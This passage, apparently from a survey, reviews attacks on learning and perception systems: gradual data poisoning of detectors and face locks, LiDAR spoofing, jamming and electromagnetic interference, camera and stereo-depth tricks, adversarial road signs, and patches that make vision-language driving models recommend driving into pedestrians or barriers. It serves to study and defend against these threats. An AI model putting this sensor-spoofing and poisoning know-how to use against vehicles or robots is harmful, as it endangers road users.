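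This limit depends on the detector continuing to accept the honest points. Once the centre has moved, some of those points fall outside the radius, so they pull the centre back less and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a rule that restores an earlier, safe state and stops learning if the detector rejects too many normal points. With a low rejection threshold, the limit stays almost the same. For the web attacks, they calculated that the attacker would need roughly 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. When they simulated one case for which the formula gave 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

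### Face templates that update themselves

A face lock on a phone in an attacker's hands may receive no honest images, whereas a busy website receives plenty of honest traffic. A face lock is also closer to a vision-based agent than a traffic detector is, because it acts on a camera image, even if all it does is unlock the phone. It compares each new image with a template, a stored set of numerical descriptions of the owner's face. Some systems update the template as the owner ages or grows a beard. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes Apple's Face ID as adding a new sample after a successful unlock if the image quality is good enough.

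Lovisotto and colleagues studied whether an attacker could gradually alter a face recognition system's template until the system accepted the attacker's undisguised face. The attacker submits a series of images, each close enough to the owner's face for the system to accept it and add it to the template. The attacker has the device and one photograph of the owner, knows the recognition network, and wears coloured glasses that change how the network represents the face. The researchers simulated the attack by drawing the glasses onto a public set of face photographs, and did not attack any phone. They used 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, three networks, and templates that began with ten images. They counted an attack as successful if the system then accepted at least half of the attacker's images without glasses. The ranges below cover the three networks.

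| How the system compares a new face | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of all stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With an average that favours recent images | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| With the closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The first two rows agree with the theory that giving more weight to recent data makes a system easier to move. These systems kept every accepted image, which is the safer design in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, but a store of ten images is very small. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, an attacker who adds as many poisoned points as there were clean ones can move the centre by about 0.7 (ln 2) radii. That takes 1,000 poisoned points against a store of 1,000, but only ten against a store of ten.

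Keeping the old images also makes the attack harder to notice, because the system still recognises the owner. Lovisotto and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the system began with five images and discarded old ones. After ten poisoned images, it rejected the owner more than 90% of the time. An owner locked out that often would probably register their face again, which would undo the attack.

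The attack succeeded much less often when the attacker had to prepare the images on a different network from the one in the lock. The success rate after ten attempts was only 5% to 30%, mostly because the lock never accepted the altered images. Even these figures may overstate what an outsider could achieve, since the researchers still used the target system to tune the rule for choosing which image to present.

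The researchers also proposed a way to detect the attack. Poisoned images all pull the template towards the same face, so the detector measures the angle between successive updates and reports an attack when it is too small. It caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned image, when the system still accepted the attacker's own face less than 6% of the time. But legitimate updates can also move the template in a steady direction. The researchers tested more than a million of them, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. With the threshold set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, the error rate was 4% to 8% for most groups but 11% to 15% for glasses, because sunglasses shift the description of a face very consistently. The simulated attacker did not try to evade the detector, for example by varying the direction of the updates.

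Systems that keep learning generally have trouble telling an attack from a legitimate change in the data. Software can watch for drift, meaning a change in the data over time, but drift detectors are often learned models themselves. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study poisoning and evasion of the drift detectors that accompany malware classifiers, and note that it was unclear how such attacks affect the detector and the classifier together. However, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found in *Can't Boil This Frog* that neural network detectors that monitor industrial control systems, and keep training as they run, seemed more robust to poisoning than models in other fields.

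### Attackers who plan ahead

Against the average-based detector, the best single step is also the best step for the whole attack. Most learners are more complicated, and the step that works best now may be a poor start to the attack. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats the problem as a Markov decision process, the same framework that describes an agent's task, with the attacker as the agent. The state consists of the victim's current model and the next honest data item. The action is the altered item that the attacker passes on. At every step, the attacker incurs one penalty for the distance between the victim's model and the attacker's target model, and another for the size of the alteration.

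In a small test, the victim was learning the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted it to settle on −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attack, which minimised the cost of each step separately. Planning 100 steps ahead reduced it to 1,265, almost as low as the 1,256 of a hypothetical attacker who knew all the future data. In ten tests on real data with two simple kinds of learner, greedy attacks again did little better than no attack, and planning did as well as knowing all the future data in all seven tests where the attacker could look 80 steps ahead.

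The planner had to be given the current model and the victim's method of updating it, and it had to be able to alter every item. It did not need to be told in advance where the honest data came from, because it could estimate that from the items it received.

However, the successful attacks made large changes early, at a high immediate penalty, and small ones later to hold the model in place. Nothing in this set-up rejects a suspicious item, so the penalty on each change is the attacker's only reason to go slowly. Going slowly helps when a system compares new data with old, as the network detector and the face lock do.

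*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studied attacks on linear classifiers that adjust their weights after each example. The attacker knew the whole data stream in advance but could make only a limited number of changes, so the position of each change mattered. Attacks that took the order of the data into account did significantly more damage than those that ignored it. Attacks also did more damage when the attacker needed to corrupt only the final model than when every intermediate model counted.

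They also found that learners whose step size shrank quickly were more vulnerable, probably because later examples could not undo the large influence of early ones. A running average over all past data also gives each new point less weight than the last. This long memory protects the average against an attacker who arrives after 1,000 clean points, but it could preserve the poison if the attacker is there from the start.

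### Normal accuracy before a sudden collapse

Developers often monitor a learning system by testing its accuracy after each update, and stop the training if accuracy falls. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed that accuracy can stay nearly normal while the model becomes fragile. Accuracy measures how well the current model performs, not how it will react to the next update.

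A small training step on a new batch of data changes the loss on a separate set of test images by roughly

−β (*g* · *h*),

where β is the step size, *g* is the gradient of the loss on the test images, and *h* is the gradient on the new batch. A gradient is the direction in which a change of the model's parameters would increase the loss fastest. In ordinary training *g* and *h* point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the step reduces the test loss. The poisoned updates gradually made the product negative, with little effect on current accuracy, until learning from an ordinary batch did harm.

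In one experiment, an image classifier was trained normally for 20,000 updates and then received 1,000 poisoned ones. Its accuracy was then 82.09%, about a point below the clean model's 83.38%. A single further update on clean data cut accuracy to 27.66%. When the clean model received one poisoned batch without the 1,000 preparatory updates, its accuracy fell to 72.07%.

That experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send a server only the resulting changes to the model. The attacker altered those changes directly. When the attacker could alter only the training images, and only slightly, the final update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points, even with every image in the preparatory batches altered. With a tenth of the images altered, accuracy fell by about 6 points. The sudden collapse is therefore much better evidence about attackers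 inside a federated system than about someone who places odd objects in front of cameras. A strict limit on the size of each change to the model kept accuracy at about 81% in the federated test, but it also slows learning from legitimate data.

Such a collapse should also be easy to catch if the developer tests every new version before release, but a device that updates itself while in use may have no such test. A targeted shift, such as making a lock open for one extra face, could pass an ordinary accuracy test because almost every answer stays the same.

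The risk to a car or robot depends largely on whether its model learns after release and who supplies the data. If a company retrains one model on recordings from thousands of vehicles, a single outsider probably controls a tiny share of them, and a small share can move a simple average only slightly. A home robot that adapts to one household is more like the phone, since a visitor might supply most of its new data for an afternoon. None of these studies gradually poisoned a deployed agent that acts on what it sees. They attacked traffic detectors, classifiers and face-recognition software, which received data that did not depend on their own actions. In a closed loop, a small shift in a robot's policy could change its later training data even after the attacker has left.

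## Laboratory tests of false signals sent to cameras and LiDAR

An attacker can spoof a sensor without access to the model or its training data, because the false measurement reaches the software in the usual format. Much of the laboratory evidence concerns LiDAR, which calculates each distance from the time light takes to return.

### How a false return adds or hides an object

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse at time τ₀ and detects its reflection, called a return, at time τ₁. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, write the distance as

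*R* = ½ *c* (τ₁ − τ₀),

where *c* is the speed of light and the half accounts for the trip out and back. A wall 30 m away returns the pulse after about 200 billionths of a second. If the return seems to arrive one billionth of a second early, the wall appears 15 cm too close. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of dots in which a detector looks for cars and people.

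An attacker can make a LiDAR register a point where there is no object by shining a laser pulse at the sensor. The simplest way is to record the LiDAR's own pulse and send it back. But *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a study presented in 2025 by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reports that a false object made this way can't be closer to the car than the attacker is. To place an object nearer, the attacker must know the LiDAR's scanning pattern and where it is pointing at that moment.

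*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can hide a real object by exploiting two ordinary features. Common LiDARs by default keep only the strongest of several returns from one direction, and driving software tends to discard points very close to the sensor. If a strong false return seems to come from just in front of the sensor, the LiDAR keeps it instead of the return from a pedestrian, and the software then discards it. The pedestrian's points disappear, and no false object appears in their place.

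A cruder method, which Sato and colleagues compare to jamming, floods the LiDAR sensor with rapid pulses and needs no precise timing. The pulses leave a scatter of random points, and the detector no longer finds the object among them.

### From the bench to a moving car

Sato and colleagues list eight earlier studies that tested such attacks on real LiDARs. The oldest, from 2015, worked from 1 m away, and none worked from more than 15 m. The LiDAR stood still in five of the eight, and no study attacked a vehicle controlled by driving software.

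Cao and colleagues were among those who attacked a moving LiDAR. They first hid pedestrians from one model, the Velodyne VLP-16, outdoors and from up to 10 m away. They then built a system to track a LiDAR on a moving vehicle. At 5 km/h, they removed 90% of the target's points 92.7% of the time. The University of Florida (2022), where some of the researchers worked, called this the first time anyone tricked a vehicle's LiDAR into deleting data about obstacles, though Sato and colleagues list a removal test from 2017.

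Removing 90% of the LiDAR points may not hide a person. Sato and colleagues, using a different LiDAR and detector, found that an attacker apparently had to remove at least 95% of the points before the detector failed completely. Cao and colleagues showed the effect on driving only in a simulator. They assumed an ideal attack, and the car hit a pedestrian at a crossing or a stopped vehicle.

Aiming becomes harder with distance, since a one-degree error misses the target by about 1.7 m at 100 m. Sato and colleagues built a device that aims automatically and tested it on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 m to the side of the lane for safety. The attack started when the car was up to 110 m away. The researchers measured its effect over the last 70 m, in four runs at each of six speeds.

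At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in all measurements between 70 and 30 m and in 96% of those between 30 and 20 m. Higher speeds did not make it less effective. The car needs 20 m to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so it cannot stop in time if it first detects the pedestrian at that distance. The car takes three seconds to get from 70 m to 20 m, which is long enough for a tracker to drop the pedestrian under the settings that Jia and colleagues describe, where an unseen object is dropped after two seconds.

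However, the road was straight and flat, and the researchers knew the height of the LiDAR. The device adjusted its aim only from side to side, so a hill or a bump could have made it miss. The researchers describe no trials in rain or fog.

### Tests on a vehicle that drove itself

The 60 km/h trials don't show what driving software would have done, because a person was driving. Sato and colleagues therefore also attacked a small development vehicle that drove itself using Autoware, an open-source driving program, and a single LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-32c.

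In the removal test, the vehicle approached an inflatable mock car at up to 5 km/h. It stopped 7 m short without an attack, but under attack it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 km/h when it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist, and it stayed there for as long as the attack continued. Both tests took place at night.

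This is direct evidence that false LiDAR data can make a whole vehicle act wrongly. It is weaker evidence about a fast car, because the 60 km/h removal trial used a different LiDAR and detector. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, but say their test site was too limited to try it. Their view seems reasonable for a car that relies on one LiDAR, but less so for a robotaxi with four LiDARs, cameras and radar. They argue that an attacker could use several devices at once, but did not test this.

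Adding a camera does not necessarily make up for missing LiDAR points. When Cao and colleagues tested their removal attack on three models that combine camera and LiDAR data, detection rates fell by 43% to 76%.

A false object, such as a wall, may cause hard braking even if it appears for only a few frames, whereas an attack that hides a real object has to last until the car can no longer stop. The likely harm from hiding an object is that the car hits a person it failed to detect, while braking for a false object may cause a traffic jam or a rear-end collision.

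### Coded and randomly timed pulses

Newer LiDARs have two features that make spoofing harder, although manufacturers added them to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another. The first is random timing, which varies when the sensor fires so that an attacker can't predict when a false return should arrive. Sato and colleagues say that this defeats precisely timed injection, and all their false walls appeared on an older model with a predictable scan. Random timing does not stop flooding, which requires no prediction.

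The second feature is pulse coding, also called fingerprinting. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but the LiDAR seems to send its pulses in pairs, vary the gap between the two, and accept a return only if the gap matches. Some pulses in a flood can still match by chance. On two coded models, the Hesai AT128 and XT32, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points in a bench test. A refined attack that used rough knowledge of where the LiDAR was scanning removed 100% on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32.

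Coding still limited the attack. The refined attack covered a 20-degree sector, and the share of points it removed on the XT32 fell to 38% when the sector was 60 degrees wide. The strength of the code also matters. Ordinary flooding removed all the points in the attacked sector on a third coded model, the Livox Mid-360.

Sato and colleagues repeated the 60 km/h trial with the AT128. The table shows the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian in this trial and in the one described above, which used a Livox Horizon and ordinary flooding. The no-attack figures come from the detection rates the researchers report for each LiDAR.

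| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The attack on the AT128 LiDAR clearly worked beyond 40 m. Between 20 and 30 m, where the car would have to start braking, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so a 50% success rate at that distance is not evidence that the attack worked. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in effectiveness mainly to their own equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so did not start the attack.

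Manufacturers could use more complex codes, but these would take more pulses. Doubling the number of pulses would double the average laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Using power for the code would also shorten the LiDAR's range.

### Electromagnetic interference with LiDAR

Random timing and coding protect only the light signal. Jin and colleagues directed radio waves at the sensor's electronics, where wires can act as unintended antennas. Weak interference in the circuit that times the returns shifted measured distances by about 10 cm, and strong interference could drown out the real signal.

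Interference could also trigger the LiDAR's fault protection. The VLP-16's internal temperature reading, normally around 40°C, swung between −200°C and 150°C under attack. The LiDAR then apparently treated its measurements as invalid and stopped reporting points. Disturbing the component that monitors the motor could also shut the LiDAR down until someone restarted it.

Jin and colleagues tested five LiDAR models. Four randomise their timing, and three of those also code their pulses. The two models without coding lost the entire point cloud, while the three with coding lost only part of it. Jin and colleagues suspect that the waves reached only some of the circuits in those three, so coding may not explain the difference. Two models shut down.

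The researchers could also add false objects to the sensor data. They created more than 16,000 false points on the VLP-16, compared with at most 3,000 in earlier laser attacks. Radio waves can create more because they affect the sensor from almost every direction, while a laser reaches only a narrow sector. The researchers produced a false pedestrian on two LiDAR models, one of which randomises its timing.

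Radio waves need much less careful aiming than a laser. From 1 m away, the antenna could point 35 degrees to the side and still hide a car. But the range is much shorter: hiding a car worked from at most 5.5 m, and shutting down a LiDAR only from 30 to 50 cm. To shut one down in traffic, an attacker would probably have to reach out to a stopped vehicle.

Jin and colleagues tried to hide the attacker's own car in tests with a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. A detector missed the car in 87.2% of frames when the car drove close to the vehicle with the LiDAR, and in 83.5% when it stood at the roadside. These figures measure the detector's output, not how the vehicle drove. The researchers did not test a commercial autonomous vehicle, and note that its extra sensors and safety measures could change the outcome.

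The four effects are probably not equally dangerous. When Jin and colleagues added distance errors of up to 10 cm to recorded driving data, five detectors kept more than 92% of their normal precision. A shutdown is drastic, but a car should notice that the data have stopped. Missing points are harder to notice because an empty patch of the point cloud can look like an empty road.

### Pulsed light and cameras that merge exposures

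Many cameras take several exposures of a scene, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them into one image. This form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging works only if the lighting stays the same during all the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted it with a pulsed light that affected some exposures more than others. On one security camera, the merged image came out darker than it would have with no added light.

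Researchers tested eight camera platforms, including a phone, two home security cameras and the comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance program OpenPilot. They compared light pulses with a steady light of the same measured strength to separate the effect of pulsing from the effect of brightness. With the pulses, 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% of frames from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker. Two other cameras mainly produced brighter images, and another lost contrast in parts of the picture.

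Frames also darkened without merging. A camera that took single exposures produced frames at least 50% darker in 27.0% of cases, but frames at least 80% darker in only 1.0%. When the baseline was a light flashing at random intervals instead of a steady light, the iPhone's rate of very dark frames halved to 24.9%. The Wyze camera's rate hardly changed, so its failure depended more clearly on the rhythm of the pulses.

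The attack needs darkness, a short distance and a light aimed almost straight at the camera. In simulations the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and in daylight the brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest distance.

The conditions in the OpenPilot test favoured the attack, with the car parked and the light 3 m in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare nearby. During the attack, OpenPilot's display showed neither the green path it normally shows on a clear road nor the red one it shows when an object is in the way.

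It isn't clear what a moving car would have done. Domeke and colleagues could not see the program's internal state, and they say the test does not establish a failure of detection, planning or control. Radar or LiDAR might still detect the cone.

Thermal cameras, which help drones and vehicles detect people in darkness or fog, also have weaknesses in image processing. The University of Florida (2026) reports that nearby heat sources can mislead them without any access to the device. *Study*, a report by the German technology site Heise, mentions three previously unknown flaws and gives phantom obstacles as an example of their effects.

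### False depth from two cameras

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without sending out any light. An object appears at a slightly different position in each image, and this shift is larger for near objects than for distant ones. To measure the shift, software has to find the point in the right image that matches each point in the left. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the mismatch between pixel *x* on the left and pixel *x* − *d* on the right as *C*(*x*, *d*). The software chooses the shift *d* that makes the mismatch smallest. If a pattern repeats every *s* pixels, then

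*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*) for every whole number *n*,

so several shifts fit about equally well. Distance is inversely proportional to the shift, so if the software picks one twice as large as the true shift, the object appears at half its real distance.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team worked both in simulation and with a real vehicle at a test site, and found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The problem can also arise without an attacker, for example from the regular bars of a fence.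 The announcement gives no success rates or speeds.

Repetition alone does not always cause an error. In one example from *DepthVanish*, the estimated distance to a small patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7.1 m, when the true distance was 7 m. The pattern had too little influence on the match, and the attack needed a more structured design. The Florida researchers found that a small pattern can cause an error if it is in the right place.

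*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) uses a printed texture to make an object blend into the background instead of seeming closer. The texture covers the whole object so that the effect lasts as the cameras' viewpoint changes. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real images from paired cameras. When they fed the results into a full set of driving perception software, the software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

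### Scratches, films and mirrors

Some attacks require physical access to the sensor but no signal or pattern. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes one on a commercial camera with two lenses. With only one lens scratched, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 m ahead, although the real surface was 21 m away. The undamaged lens did not correct the error because the system needs both images to calculate depth.

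A transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle can shift a sensor's whole field of view. Calipari and colleagues (abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026) tested such a film over LiDARs and cameras in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. A 20-degree shift would make an object 20 m straight ahead appear about 7 m to one side. Shifts of this size significantly disturbed the vehicle's LiDAR-based estimate of its own movement and its camera-based lane detection.

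The detector's confidence scores barely changed, because a car seen through the film still looks like a car, so checking those scores would probably miss the attack. The error also lasts as long as the film stays in place, like the constant false offset in the lane-keeping example, so steering corrections can't reveal it. Calipari and colleagues say the error could make a vehicle enter the opposite lane. A second sensor not covered by the film might expose the shift.

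A mirror outside the vehicle can cause false LiDAR readings. The sensor calculates an object's position as if light had travelled in a straight line, so when a mirror deflects a pulse onto an object, the object appears in the wrong place. A mirror can also deflect light away from a real obstacle and leave a gap in the point cloud. Yahia and colleagues, in the same USENIX programme, tested both effects on a full autonomous vehicle running Autoware and traced the errors from perception to planning and control. False objects led to emergency braking. Coded pulses are unlikely to help against mirrors because the returning light is the LiDAR's own.

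## Altered road signs and patches: from fooled detector to simulated driving

An attacker who alters a road sign needs no equipment near the car, and the car's sensors keep working normally. The best-known test of this attack appeared at a computer vision conference in 2018, and researchers have since argued about what it means for driving.

### The 2018 stop-sign experiments

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make a neural network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They printed a full-size poster of a stop sign with faint changes across its surface. They also put stickers on a real sign, made to look like graffiti in one version and black-and-white abstract art in another. They attacked two classifiers, networks that give a single label to a whole picture. They had built both and knew their internals.

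In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 m away, some well to the side. The first network gave the poster and the art stickers the intended label in all 15 photos, and the graffiti stickers in 10. The second network gave the art stickers made for it the intended label in 12. For the drive-by tests, the researchers fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 76 m away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth video frame. The first network gave the poster the intended label in every classified frame and the art stickers in 84.8% of them. The second network did so for its art stickers in 87.5%. The first network recognised the unaltered sign every time in baseline tests.

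No vehicle acted on any of these labels. A person drove the car, and the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before passing it to the network. When they varied the crop at random, the art stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on one network and 60% on the other, though the label was still wrong at least 90% of the time. The stationary tests covered only the last part of an approach. At 12 m, a car travelling at 30 mph is too close to stop in time, so a misread sign makes little difference.

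A driving system also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, cites several studies that found that the altered signs of the time did not fool detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their method to a detector, and other teams published stronger attacks. These studies still counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign.

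### When the simulated car had to brake

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They tried three published attacks, including the detector version of the 2018 method, on four detectors in five combinations. They printed full-size altered signs and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m to measure the detection rate for each stretch of the approach. In a simulator, they then randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output so that detection rates matched those measurements. A tracker, a planner from the driving software Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot used this output to control the simulated car.

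The car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors. They worked mostly at distances where missing the sign did not prevent the car from stopping in time. One attack on the detector YOLO v3 succeeded 53.1% of the time overall, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. That was enough for the tracker to start tracking it before a car at 30 mph had to brake.

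The highest rate, 71.2%, is even less impressive because it comes from YOLO v2, which misses even unaltered signs beyond 20 m, and five of the nine stretches of road are beyond that distance. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

Wang and colleagues identified two gaps in the design of the earlier attacks. One concerns the size of the sign in the image. The earlier designers had treated all sizes as equally common, but a moving camera records many more frames in which the sign is small. If the sign has real size *L* and is at distance *D*, and the camera has focal length *f*, its size in the image is

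*s* = *fL*/*D*.

As a car approaches a sign at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². The sign's image doubles in size as the distance shrinks from 40 m to 20 m and doubles again from 20 m to 10 m, but the first doubling takes twice as long.

The designers of the earlier attacks also had not considered which distances matter to the car. Inside the braking distance, the car can't stop in time whatever the detector reports. Very far away, the detector can't detect the sign even without an attack. An attack can only affect whether the car stops at the distances in between, where the earlier attacks were weak.

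The researchers then designed attacks for the whole system, with both gaps closed. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign, based on ten trials for each figure. It leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes failed to stop for an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Speed | Earlier attack | Attack designed for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
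| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% (after a further adjustment) |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Closing only the size gap raised it by 20 points, and closing only the distance gap raised it by 28. The detectors' miss rate rose by a third overall but more than doubled in the stretch that matters. Reporting only the overall rate would have made the new attacks look like a modest improvement.

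When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes at 35 mph, one of the earlier attacks did cause violations in 18% of runs on average. All of them happened when the car braked gently. At that speed, gentle braking takes about 36 m and hard braking about 20 m, so a car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works better.

The tracker settings also matter. According to Wang and colleagues, Apollo's tracker drops an object after 6 missed frames and Autoware's after 5, while Jia and colleagues describe a limit of 60. If the detector has an independent 90% chance of missing each frame, the chance of six misses in a row is 53%. With gentle braking, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's.

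Pedestrians were easier to hide. An earlier attack, a printed T-shirt that makes its wearer hard to detect, led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. At 25 mph, the original shirt caused a collision in 20% of runs with one detector and in none with the other two, but at 35 mph it caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs.

The simulation may understate what the earlier attacks can do, because it dropped detections independently. On a real road, misses come in clusters, which makes it easier to lose a track. The simulation may also overstate the danger, because the attackers knew the detectors' internals and the simulated car had no second sensor to check the camera.

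Some researchers still test only the detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed patches on trucks in the driving simulator CARLA, but used the simulator only to produce pictures for the detector. They measured the loss of detection accuracy and did not test how a car would respond.

### Complete driving agents in CARLA

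Wang and colleagues built their own driving system from existing parts. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) instead attacked three finished agents that other teams had entered in a public driving competition, without changing the agents' code. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, date from 2021 and 2022 and steer by camera without LiDAR. The attacker knew the weights of each agent's neural network but had no access to its other parts.

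The researchers placed patches at two spots in a simulated town, a straight road and a right turn. With no patch, all three agents drove through both without a fault. On the straight road, a patch designed to stop the car worked against all three agents, and none completed its route. The result was the same in three repeated trials with TCP, while a patch of random noise had no effect.

Patches designed to steer the car changed the outputs of the networks TCP and NEAT but failed to steer it. Both networks output waypoints, the points that the car should drive through next. On the straight road, the patch turned TCP's waypoints to the left, towards the opposing lane, but the car stayed in its lane. At the right turn, patches made both networks plan a gentler turn, but the car still followed the road.

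Two things outside the networks prevented the error. Both agents have a rule that compares the waypoints with the next GPS target on the route. If the waypoints point too far away from the target, the agent ignores them and steers towards it. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the patches pushed the car out of its lane. With the rule off in NEAT, the car still made the turn. Wong and colleagues think this was probably due to NEAT's PID controller, a standard procedure that computes steering from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

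The researchers also bypassed the network and fed in a constant command to turn left. With the GPS rule on, neither car left its lane. They calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

The difference between stopping and steering makes sense because a GPS route shows where the road goes, but not whether an obstacle is ahead. The agent can catch a false turn by checking it against the route, but a car that stops for no reason is still on its route. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such rules caused mistakes in ordinary driving.

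The study shows no steering result for Rails, which would have been a useful comparison because it outputs steering and braking commands directly and doesn't use GPS targets. Two locations are also too few to estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

### Driving systems built on language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. It describes the scene, explains what matters in it and recommends an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compared patch attacks on three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. The attacker had only black-box access to the models.

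In one scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing, and a patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel is meant to make the model recommend driving on. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning towards the barrier.

Across both scenarios, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The longest unbroken run of unsafe recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, sampled half a second apart, or three seconds or more. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring agreement across three to five frames would not help, which seems plausible, although they did not test one.

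The models' written descriptions partly show what went wrong. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without a patch, but in only 21.2% with one. LeapVAD, which has a separate step for listing critical objects, still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. It therefore apparently did both in at least 16.6% of frames, which suggests that a model can detect a pedestrian and still recommend the unsafe action. However, mentions were counted using keywords that included "crossing", so some may refer to the crosswalk.

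Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, but they report no collisions or lane departures. Their success rate measures recommendations, so it is closer to the waypoint errors in Wong and colleagues' study than to a rate of lane departures.

The group then tested whether an attacker needs to know which model a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tried patches made for one of the three models on the other two, with five trials per scenario. At the crosswalk, the patches succeeded in 72% to 84% of frames on the model they were made for and in 58% to 72% on a different one. The attacker still needed to query one of the three models thousands of times.

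Differences between the models are less certain. In the first paper, Dolphins was the easiest to fool at the crosswalk. In the second, it was OmniDrive, whose rate rose from 71.8% to 84.4% in what appears to be the same scenario.

General chat models were harder to fool. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them, all from 2024 and 2025, on single photographs of roads. Each photograph contained a faint patch, developed on other models, that covered about 1% of the picture. The researchers asked each model which object was most likely to influence the car's next decision. Depending on the model, 10.9% to 40.3% of the answers described a stop sign that wasn't there.

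The researchers also asked the models what the car should do next, and the false sign influenced 10.3% to 38.5% of the answers. The tests did not include a driving system, and Guo and colleagues left out specialised models such as Dolphins because they consider these too closely fitted to particular datasets. The gap between their rates and those of Fernandez and colleagues could therefore come from the models, the smaller and fainter patch, or the attacker's lack of access to the target.

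### Fewer stages and fewer checks

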